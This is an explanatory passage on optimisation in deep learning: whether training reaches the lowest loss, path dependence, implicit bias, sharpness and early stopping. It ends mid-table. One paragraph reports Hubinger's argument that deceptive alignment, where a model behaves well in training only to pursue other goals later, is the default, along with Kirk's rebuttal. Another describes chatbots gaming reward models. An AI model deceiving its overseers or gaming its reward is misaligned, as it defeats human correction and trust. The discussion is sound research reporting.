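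This result does not settle whether GELU networks reach the lowest loss, because the stationary point may be a saddle or a spurious minimum. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded, which is false in the cases from the first section where no minimiser exists and the weights grow forever. The version for Adam uses the gradient of the full training loss, with no batch noise. The guaranteed convergence can also be very slow. If the learning rate falls as 1/k, where k is the step number, the bound on the remaining distance from the final loss is a constant divided by 1 + ½ + … + 1/k. That sum is only about 14 after a million steps, and the constant is not specified in the theorem.

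### Reached, approached or missed

The table sorts the training problems by what happens to the training loss. "Approached" means the loss gets as close to its lowest value as you like if you train for long enough.

| Type of problem | Lowest training loss | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, network far wider than the number of examples | Zero | Approached exponentially fast, with high probability, and the weights settle at a global minimiser |
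| Cross-entropy, network that classifies every training example correctly | Infimum of zero, which no weights attain | Approached in practice, as on CIFAR-10, but never reached |
| ReLU network too small to fit its data, with dead units | Above zero | Missed, possibly by very little |
| Any network too small to fit its data, SGD with a constant learning rate | Above zero | Missed because of the noise floor |
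| Very deep and very narrow ReLU network | Usually above zero | Missed, because the network often outputs a constant |
| GELU network, bounded weights, shrinking learning rate | Either | Converges to a stationary point, which may or may not have the lowest loss |

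## How far does the result depend on the path of training?

A loss with many global minima does not determine which of them training reaches. For example, suppose a model with two weights computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 1) and desired output 2. The loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is convex, and it is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2.

The gradient is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)·(1, 1). Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both end points are exact optima, so the difference between them comes only from the path.

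The two models agree on every input that is a multiple of (1, 1). For example, both output 6 on (3, 3). But on (1, 0) one outputs 1 and the other 2.5, and the training example provides no evidence for one answer over the other.

### Implicit bias

An implicit bias is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss. The best-known case is gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss and more weights than examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that if the weights start at zero, they converge to the exact solution with the smallest norm. In the example, the sum of squared weights is 2 for (1, 1) and 6.5 for (2.5, −0.5).

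The proof uses the fact that each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. A run that starts at zero can therefore reach only linear combinations of the training inputs. Let w* be its end point and w any other exact solution. The difference w − w* gives an output of zero on every training input, so it is perpendicular to all of them, and therefore to w*. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖w − w*‖², so w has a larger norm than w*. For w = (2.5, −0.5), the sum is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5.

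Networks normally start from small random weights, not from zero. If both weights in the example start within 0.01 of zero, each ends within 0.01 of 1. Runs with different random starts therefore end in almost the same place, so training can have a strong implicit bias but weak path dependence.

### When the weights grow forever

With cross-entropy there may be no minimiser to converge to, as in the one-weight model of the first section. But a linear classifier's labels depend only on the direction of its weights, and that direction can converge while the length grows without limit.

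Soudry and colleagues worked out this direction for linearly separable data, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. A linear classifier draws a boundary between the two labels, and its margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. They proved that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate approaches the direction with the largest possible margin, from any start. After t steps the weights are

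w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets. The reason is that the loss falls exponentially as an example's score grows. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and these are the ones that determine the maximum margin.

The weights converge to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. Suppose two examples with label 1 have inputs (1, 0) and (0, ½), and training starts from zero weights and takes infinitely small gradient steps on the summed loss e^(−h), which is close to the log loss for large scores h. At time t, the weights are w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = 2·log(1 + t/4). Their ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 2, its value in the maximum-margin direction.

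| Time t | Training loss | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 1.80 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.90 |

Starting from (3, 0) instead of (0, 0) lowers the ratio at t = 100 from 1.41 to 1.36, but at t = 10,000 the difference is less than 0.001. The effect of the starting point soon fades here, whereas with the squared loss it is permanent. The result depends instead on the length of the run, since no practical run gets close to the limit.

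### Changing the optimiser

The choice of optimiser affects how quickly training reaches a minimum and, unless the loss is convex with a single minimum, can also affect which minimum it reaches. Suppose a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ is trained on one example with input (2, 1) and desired output 5, so that every solution satisfies 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction (2, 1) and ends at (2, 1). Adam divides each weight's gradient by its size, so both weights move at the same speed and end at about (1.67, 1.67). Soudry and colleagues stress that their maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam changes it.

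Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. One of their examples multiplies each weight's gradient by |w|^β, which slows the updates to small weights. The table shows where this method ends up on the first example, w₁ + w₂ = 2, starting from (0.1, 0.2) with infinitely small steps.

| Optimiser | End point |
|---|---|
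| Gradient descent | (0.95, 1.05) |
| Gradient times the weight's size (β = 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Gradient times the weight's size squared (β = 2) | (0.18, 1.82) |

All three end points have zero loss, but the last is nearly sparse, meaning that one weight accounts for almost all of the output. In a large network, you could delete many of the small weights with little effect. But training is slower, because small weights barely change.

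Their experiments use Shampoo, an optimiser that, unlike Adam, takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from identical weights, and each had its own tuned settings. At the end, the network trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy on the three tasks. Its hidden units' outputs also varied along fewer directions, which may be why later tasks interfered less with earlier ones. In a second test, networks learned the digits two at a time. The network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

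These are small networks on an easy data set, and Pascanu and colleagues present them as illustrations. They acknowledge the objection that rewriting the model's weights in another form could achieve the same effect as changing the optimiser, but point out that someone fine-tuning an existing large model (training it further on a new task) often cannot change its architecture.

### Two copies of the same network

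Unlike the examples so far, deep networks have no formula for the end point of training, so researchers measure path dependence by training the same network twice.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, with different data orders and random augmentations. They measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They defined the error barrier as the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two ends, and treated anything below two percentage points as zero. The curved low-loss paths described in the second section can exist even where this barrier is high.

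Only the smallest network, an MNIST classifier, had no barrier. For the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it. The copies ended with a barrier between them only if they were made before a certain point in training. Measured by test error, this point came after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Late copies have less time to drift apart, so the group also gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length run after the split and found the same barriers.

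In these experiments, different batches keep pushing the copies apart, so one can't tell how much of the divergence comes from this noise and how much from training itself. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in noise by copying a network at a chosen time, nudging the weights of one copy once, and training both on the same batches with the same augmentations. Any final difference between them comes from that one nudge.

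They compared the results in four ways:

- the distance between the two sets of weights
- the loss barrier on the straight line between them
- the same barrier after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as possible
- the similarity of the outputs of the last hidden block on the same images

For trained weights θ and θ′, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

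L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

where L is the training loss. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same nudges produced much smaller barriers, and after half of training only nudges of about 10% of the starting scale produced any. Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start all made runs less sensitive. Combining the wide, shallow design with the slower increase reduced the barriers further but did not eliminate them. Despite the title, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would in a standard model of chaos.

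### What a barrier does and doesn't measure

A barrier measures how much the loss rises between two networks, so it is not a reliable guide to whether they compute the same function. In the earlier two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function but have a barrier of ½ between them. On the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, the barrier between (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) is zero, but the two models give different outputs for the input (1, 0).

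If the nudge had only shuffled equivalent units, matching them up again should lower the loss barrier between the copies. Kwok and colleagues found that it didn't, and concluded that the copies had learned different functions. Their matching method is approximate, so a better one might still find a connection, but they think this unlikely. *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, by Ito, Yamada and colleagues, recounts earlier studies of networks with different random starts, where reordering the units did make a low-loss straight line possible, but only between very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 with layers 32 times their usual width.

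The second problem also occurs in practice. Kwok and colleagues found that the hidden outputs of networks with no barrier between them still differed somewhat.

Fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already contain a lot of structure, was generally more stable than training from scratch. Longer pre-training made it more stable still for image classifiers, but language models did not follow this pattern. With BERT, on two of the five tasks tested, fine-tuning from the end of pre-training gave larger barriers than starting from earlier saved states. With OLMo, a larger language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, longer pre-training could also reduce stability.

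### What training erases and what it keeps

The starting weights may affect the final network even when every run fits the training data. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer ResNet by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each factor. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% for every factor, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest factor to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

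The table gives the gap between the best and the worst starting factor for batches of 128. The first four rows all use the low learning rate of 0.001.

| Training method | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| Muon, a newer optimiser | 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 |
| Standard tuned recipe (SGD, rate 0.1, momentum, weight penalty, augmentation) | 0.0 |

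The standard recipe also had the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

The two-weight network shows why. With infinitely small steps, u² − v² never changes, so a run from (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49) and a run from (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1). With a learning rate η, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error. If training fits the example, r goes to zero and whatever remains of u² − v² stays. If the desired output is instead randomly 0.5 or 1.5 at each step, r never settles at zero, and u² − v² halves about every 27,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and every 2.8 million at 0.001. Persistent gradient noise in SGD therefore erases the effect of the starting point, at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate.

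A weight penalty works faster than SGD noise at small learning rates. A penalty of strength λ shrinks u² − v² by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, so with λ = 0.01 the difference halves every 3,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and every 35,000 at 0.001. Das and colleagues proved such rates for small linear networks and used them as a rough guide to the ResNet results. They estimated the total erasing effect of SGD noise at about 0.0007 after 300 epochs at the low learning rate, about 0.012 after 5,000 epochs, and about 4.7 in a run with a tenfold higher rate and batches of 16, where the gap fell from 22.8 to 9.7 points.

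Das and colleagues found that Adam and the weight penalty erase the effect of the starting scale, while Kwok and colleagues found that the same two methods make runs more sensitive to tiny nudges. These findings can both hold because the first study measured average accuracy, which two runs can share while ending in different regions of weight space. Das and colleagues also tested only the scale of the starting weights, on one family of networks and one data set.

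In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks from identical weights on the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, in opposite orders. Both networks in a pair then trained on the same sequence of batches with all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points. Even so, they disagreed on about 3% of test images, and their hidden outputs differed, with an average score of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. In the five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 shared steps, the score was 0.190 and the accuracy gap was 0.18 points.

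At that point both networks were wrong on less than 2% of the test images, so their mistakes were probably mostly on different images. The difference did not amount to lost information, since a new output layer trained on 500 examples per digit performed almost equally well with either network's hidden outputs. Mutlu's score doesn't measure how much of the difference is due to the order of the tasks. Given the results of Kwok and colleagues, much smaller early differences might also have lasting effects. Replacing ReLU with a version that has a small slope for negative inputs lowered the score by 0.040 on average, which suggests that units without a gradient help preserve the effect of early training.

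### Same accuracy, different answers

Language models show a similar split between overall accuracy and individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed in their random starting weights and the composition of their batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across runs. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in the loss.

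Individual answers were less consistent. The group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. For four-option questions with 25% chance agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from questions on which a model is close to guessing, where a tiny difference in the scores changes the answer. The models are also small by current standards.

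On inputs unlike the training data, the training loss restricts a network's output even less, but this doesn't always lead to path dependence. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes an image classifier that sees one shape only in blue and another only in red. Colour and shape predict the label equally well in training, but when the colours are swapped, the implicit bias consistently leads trained networks to follow colour. As an example of path dependence, Hubinger cites a study of BERT models fine-tuned on exactly the same data, in which some models generalised to other tasks in almost the same way and others did so completely differently.

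*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent too, because smaller models pre-trained close to convergence end up with similar mechanisms after fine-tuning, those further from convergence don't, and the largest models stop pre-training far from convergence. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning BERT and OLMo less stable, which makes the link between convergence and similar mechanisms doubtful.

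When several possible AI systems would do equally well in training, predicting which one training will produce depends on how path-dependent training is. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares a system that has the goals its developers intended with a deceptively aligned one, which has other goals and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue them later. If path dependence is high, similar runs can produce either system, so forecasters must follow the steps towards each and estimate how much each step lowers the loss. If it is low, similar runs converge to essentially the same simple solution, so forecasters can compare how simple the two systems are. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of evidence that gradient descent finds particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data would, and argued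 that deception is the default outcome. Robert Kirk disputed the analysis of both cases in a reply. Kirk argued that a deceptive system needs an internal representation of the training objective to behave well, so a system that simply takes that objective as its goal need not be more complex or harder to reach. The experiments on path dependence don't resolve this disagreement, because none of them measured goals, and a property such as accuracy can be almost independent of the path even when individual answers depend on it.

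## Would the exact optimum be a better model?

Training often stops short of the lowest training loss, and the shortfall may or may not matter for predictions on new examples. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, measure its cost by comparing four predictors:

- f*, the best possible predictor of any kind
- f_F, the predictor with the lowest true risk that the chosen model can compute
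- fₙ, the predictor with the lowest training loss on the n examples
- f̃, the predictor that training returns

A model's excess error is the amount by which its true risk exceeds that of f*. It is the sum of three differences:

R(f̃) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(fₙ) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃) − R(fₙ)]

These are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. A larger model lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, and more data lowers the estimation error. A better optimiser can reduce only the optimisation error.

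Suppose the approximation error is 0.01, the estimation error 0.02 and the optimisation error 0.001, for a total of 0.031. A perfect optimiser would reduce the total by 0.001, or about 3%. Doubling the number of examples, n, would reduce it by about 0.006 if the estimation error is proportional to 1/√n, and by 0.01 if it is proportional to 1/n. Bottou and Bousquet see no need to minimise the training loss with great accuracy, because it only approximates the true risk.

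The split assumes a single fₙ, but an overparameterised deep network has many minimisers of the training loss, and their true risks can be very different. The optimisation error can also be negative, because f̃ may predict better than fₙ.

### What a fixed computing budget buys

Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem, you can run the optimiser until the optimisation error is negligible. In a large-scale problem, exact minimisation takes time that could go into processing more examples.

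They worked out the trade-off for convex losses and models that are linear in their weights. To bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, gradient descent needs about κ·log(1/ρ) steps, each using all n training examples. SGD with a shrinking learning rate needs about νκ²/ρ steps, each using one example. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, and ν measures the gradient noise relative to the curvature. SGD's formula does not include n. The table shows how many examples each method processes if n is a million and κ and ν are both 10, ignoring constant factors.

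| Distance from the lowest training loss (ρ) | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 million | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 69 million | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 138 million | 1 billion |

With an estimation error of 0.02, a distance of 0.001 is close enough, and SGD reaches it with about a seventieth of the work of gradient descent. Gradient descent needs less work only at a precision too fine to make a real difference to the true risk. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic methods generalise best on large problems "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". The budget argument also applies to deep networks, although these formulas don't, because the networks' losses are not convex.

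### Deeper minima that predict worse

In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that is much better at lowering the training loss. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses it to choose the direction of each step. Their version then searched along that direction for the best step length. It used all the training images at every step, while SGD used batches of 64.

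Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on the MNIST digits, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The networks were a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 units, a small convolutional network called LeNet, an LSTM that reads each image as a sequence, and an autoencoder that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. They started each optimiser from 75 random settings of the weights and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

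L-BFGS reached a considerably lower average training loss than SGD on all four networks. On every network except the autoencoder, however, its test loss fell to a minimum and then rose sharply as training continued. When Yu and Morozov took each run at its lowest test loss, the two optimisers performed about equally well. The deeper minima therefore brought no benefit, and anyone who trained all the way to them ended up with a worse model. (Choosing the stopping point on the test images flatters both methods slightly.)

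The two optimisers also ended in different regions of weight space. The table gives the standard deviation of the weights, first at the lowest training loss and then at the lowest test loss.

| Network | SGD, lowest training loss | L-BFGS, lowest training loss | SGD, lowest test loss | L-BFGS, lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.139 | 0.234 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| LeNet | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
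| LSTM | 0.324 | 0.733 | 0.259 | 0.476 |
| Autoencoder | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 0.161 |

Yu and Morozov also searched for low-loss curved paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each set. The barriers on these paths were lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions, again except for the autoencoder.

Larger weights can raise the test loss even if the network makes no new mistakes. Suppose a classifier with two labels gets every training example right with a score of 5, and gets 99 of 100 test examples right with the same score. On the remaining test example, it gives the wrong label a score of 5. The training loss is 0.0067 and the test loss is 0.057. If larger weights double all the scores, the training loss falls to 0.00005 but the test loss rises to 0.10, because the loss on the one mistake rises from about 5 to about 10. The test accuracy is still 99%. A rising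 test loss therefore matters to someone who relies on the predicted probabilities, but not necessarily to someone who only needs the label.

Yu and Morozov changed both the use of curvature and the batch noise, so their experiment can't show which one made the difference. In work that Pascanu and colleagues cite, Amari questions whether methods that use curvature generalise worse as a rule. He argues that correcting for curvature should help when the labels are noisy, and that plain gradient descent should do better when they are clean, as they mostly are in MNIST.

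### Equal fit, unequal predictions

A good network and a bad one can also have the same training loss. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained image classifiers on random labels, using several copies of each training image with some pixels blanked out. They then continued training on the true labels. The table compares the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet trained this way with that of the same network trained from an ordinary random start. Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case.

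| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

From the bad start, plain SGD moved the weights by only about a fifth of their final length, compared with 95% from a random start. It changed the memorising network just enough to fit the true labels. With any two of the three additions, the starting point made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with three other architectures and three other data sets, and on CIFAR-100 the drop in test accuracy reached 40 points.

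The experiment shows that SGD's implicit bias doesn't lead to a good solution from every starting point. It doesn't show that SGD finds bad solutions under normal conditions, because training doesn't normally start from a network that has memorised random labels. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, thought it overstated its case by calling explicit regularisation stronger than implicit bias, and suggested "can be stronger". They also noted that in networks with normalisation layers, the effect of a weight penalty is hard to separate from that of the learning rate.

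In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether good predictions depend on the noise in SGD. They trained the same kind of ResNet on CIFAR-10, computing the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step, and changed the training procedure until it matched SGD. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
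|---|---|---|
| Full batch, settings tuned for SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, slower warm-up of the learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's length) | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |
| SGD with batches of 128, for comparison | 117,000 | 95.70% |

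Much of the original 20-point gap came from a failure to optimise. After Geiping and colleagues added clipping, the full-batch run reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its error on new images was still about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. A difference in training loss could not explain the remaining gap, which the gradient penalty closed.

The penalty imitates an effect of taking steps of finite length. On the loss ½λw² with ηλ = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.9, while infinitely small steps over the same time would multiply it by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. Adding η/4 times the squared gradient to the loss changes the second factor to e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.900, which nearly matches the real step. For SGD, the corresponding extra term is η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. SGD therefore behaves as if its loss included a penalty that favors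 weights at which every batch has a small gradient, and Geiping and colleagues added such a penalty explicitly.

Their runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, they created ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same copies reached 95.20%.

So gradient noise isn't necessary for good generalisation, at least on this task. SGD needs far less computation, though, because the full-batch runs made ten times as many passes through the data and did extra work for the penalty. The result also doesn't suggest that the lowest training loss is enough by itself, since the full-batch runs needed a regulariser to replace SGD's implicit regularisation.

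### Flat and sharp minima

Flatness is one proposed difference between good and bad minima. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that regions of low curvature correspond to simpler models. Keskar and colleagues revived it in 2017 with experiments in which training with large batches led to sharp minima and training with small batches led to flat ones.

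Intuitively, the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the training loss is ½λw², with curvature λ, and the shift is 0.1, the test loss at the training minimum is ½λ·0.01, which is 0.01 for λ = 2 and 1 for λ = 200.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that you can make a ReLU network's minimum as sharp as you like without changing the function it computes. In the two-weight network from the second section, for example, the curvature at a solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). All three settings give the same output for every input, so they have the same true risk. Sharpness measured this way therefore can't determine how well a network generalises.

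One reply is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces ordinary distance between weights with one based on the Fisher information matrix, which reflects how much the network's predictions change as the weights change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another such measure, but reports that these measures differ in how closely they correlate with generalisation.

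Another reply is that training doesn't reach all the rescaled copies. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum with a sharpness above 20, so it would leave (10, 0.1). Sharpness could still be informative among networks found by the same optimiser, and Geiping and colleagues cite a large comparison in which flatness measures were the most promising predictors of generalisation. This reply is weaker for comparisons between optimisers. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) therefore examines whether there are ways besides rescaling to change a network's sharpness without changing its function, and whether the newer optimiser Muon might favour them.

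*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) weakens the general claim further. In its large experiments, weight penalties, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima, often led to sharper minima. These sharper networks could also generalise better and give more reliable probabilities. In simpler experiments, a tighter boundary between two classes made the minimum sharper even when the network generalised perfectly. The paper's explanation is that sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn.

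Flatness isn't enough for good generalisation either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minimisers of the training loss can generalise poorly even in convex problems. The usual account is that flat minima take up more volume in weight space, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that this account leaves out the amount of data, and so doesn't explain why deep learning works well only on large data sets. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) adds that guarantees for all minima below a given sharpness become uninformative once that sharpness is too high.

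Huang and Deng still support the idea in their review. They argue that SGD favours flat regions because its noise is strongest in the sharpest directions, although they note that some kinds of label noise can reverse this. They link flatness to generalisation through bounds that compare the loss at one point with the average loss over a surrounding region. When the loss is low across a large region, the training data has not fixed the weights very precisely, and the bound is tighter.

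On this evidence, flatness is a reasonable clue to which model is better when you compare similar networks trained in similar ways, but a poor one when the tasks, regularisers or optimisers differ. Neither side claims that a lower training loss alone makes a better model, because flatness is used to choose between solutions that fit the training data about equally well.

### When a lower loss is what you want

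For some problems, minimising the loss more accurately does help. *Deep Theory of Functional Connections* trains networks to solve differential equations. The loss is the squared amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation at a set of points. There are no noisy labels to memorise, and you can check the loss at any new point. The study compared Adam, the quasi-Newton method BFGS, and Adam followed by BFGS on four problems. BFGS alone gave the smallest error in the solution on all four. In Yu and Morozov's experiments, however, a low-memory version of BFGS overfitted the digits.

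*Precision Machine Learning* finds a similar need for better optimisers when networks must fit a function with very high accuracy. In one experiment, a network with layers 40 units wide learned to imitate one 3 units wide, so the larger network could represent the target exactly. After 30,000 steps of Adam, the loss around the weights looked like a long, narrow canyon. The gradient pointed mostly towards the steep walls and hardly at all along the floor, where further progress was possible. In such cases, standard optimisers can leave a significant optimisation error.

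### When the loss stands in for something else

The three-way split assumes that the user cares about the true risk, but the true risk is often only a proxy for what the user wants. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful chatbot answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. The scores are a good guide at first, but with enough training the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called reward-model overoptimisation.

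Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its scores. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

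For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula described the gain in the large model's score:

gain = d·(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The divergence for best-of-n is about log n − 1 + 1/n, so the gain is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for about 150, falls to 0.81 for 10,000, and returns to zero for 24 million. The small model's score rises at each of these steps.

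Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A better optimiser for the language model would only have passed the peak sooner. This problem also differs from ordinary overfitting, because training the language model on more questions does not correct a fault in the reward model.

### Deciding whether to push the loss lower

You can't tell from the training loss alone whether it is worth lowering further, but comparing it with the test loss helps. If both are around 0.5, for example, the network hasn't fitted its training data closely, so a better optimiser, a longer run or a larger network might improve its predictions. But if no predictor can get a loss much below 0.5, as can happen when the labels are partly random, none of these will help much.

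Suppose the training loss is 0.001 and the test loss is 0.3. Removing the last 0.001 of training loss can't directly reduce the test loss much, so more data or a different regulariser is a better use of resources. Further training can still change the predictions, though. In a linear classifier, for example, it keeps moving the boundary towards the maximum margin long after the loss is tiny, which may improve accuracy. The weights may instead just grow and make the mistakes more confident, as in the example with scores of 5 and 10.

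If the test loss rises while the training loss falls, further optimisation is making the predicted probabilities worse, and accuracy on held-out examples shows whether the predicted labels are getting worse too. When the model is trained on a proxy, such as a reward model's score, the score can keep improving even on held-out examples while performance on the real goal declines. Detecting this requires measuring the goal separately, for example with fresh human judgements.

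## What does early stopping do, and when does it help?

Early stopping is the usual response when the test loss rises while the training loss is still falling. You end the run, or go back to an earlier state of the network, and accept a higher training loss than the run could have reached.

You need three sets of examples to do early stopping fairly. You compute gradients on the training set, measure the loss on the validation set after each epoch, and use the test set only after choosing which epoch's network to keep. The lowest of many noisy validation losses is partly luck, so it makes the chosen network look better than it is.

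The program saves the weights after every epoch, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. The common stopping rule has one setting, the patience, which is how many epochs in a row can pass without a new lowest validation loss before training stops. Suppose the validation losses are 0.60, 0.48, 0.41, 0.43, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.39. With a patience of 3, training stops after epoch 6, and you keep the weights from epoch 3. With a patience of 4, training continues to epoch 7 and reaches 0.39. You can also finish the planned run and pick the best checkpoint afterwards, which takes more computing time but can't miss a better checkpoint later in the run.

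### Which measure to watch

The validation measure can be the training loss, a different loss, or the quantity you care about, such as accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared these choices using networks with one hidden layer on 26 small tabular data sets and a 50-layer ResNet on two image data sets. They ran every network for its full number of epochs and then worked out where a patience of 20 would have stopped it. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test result fell short of the best at any epoch, as a percentage of that best.

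For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table shows the shortfall that only 5% of runs exceeded. Macro-F1 is a score that counts every class equally, however rare.

| Data and target | Full run, pick by cross-entropy | Full run, pick by target | Patience, watch cross-entropy | Patience, watch target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
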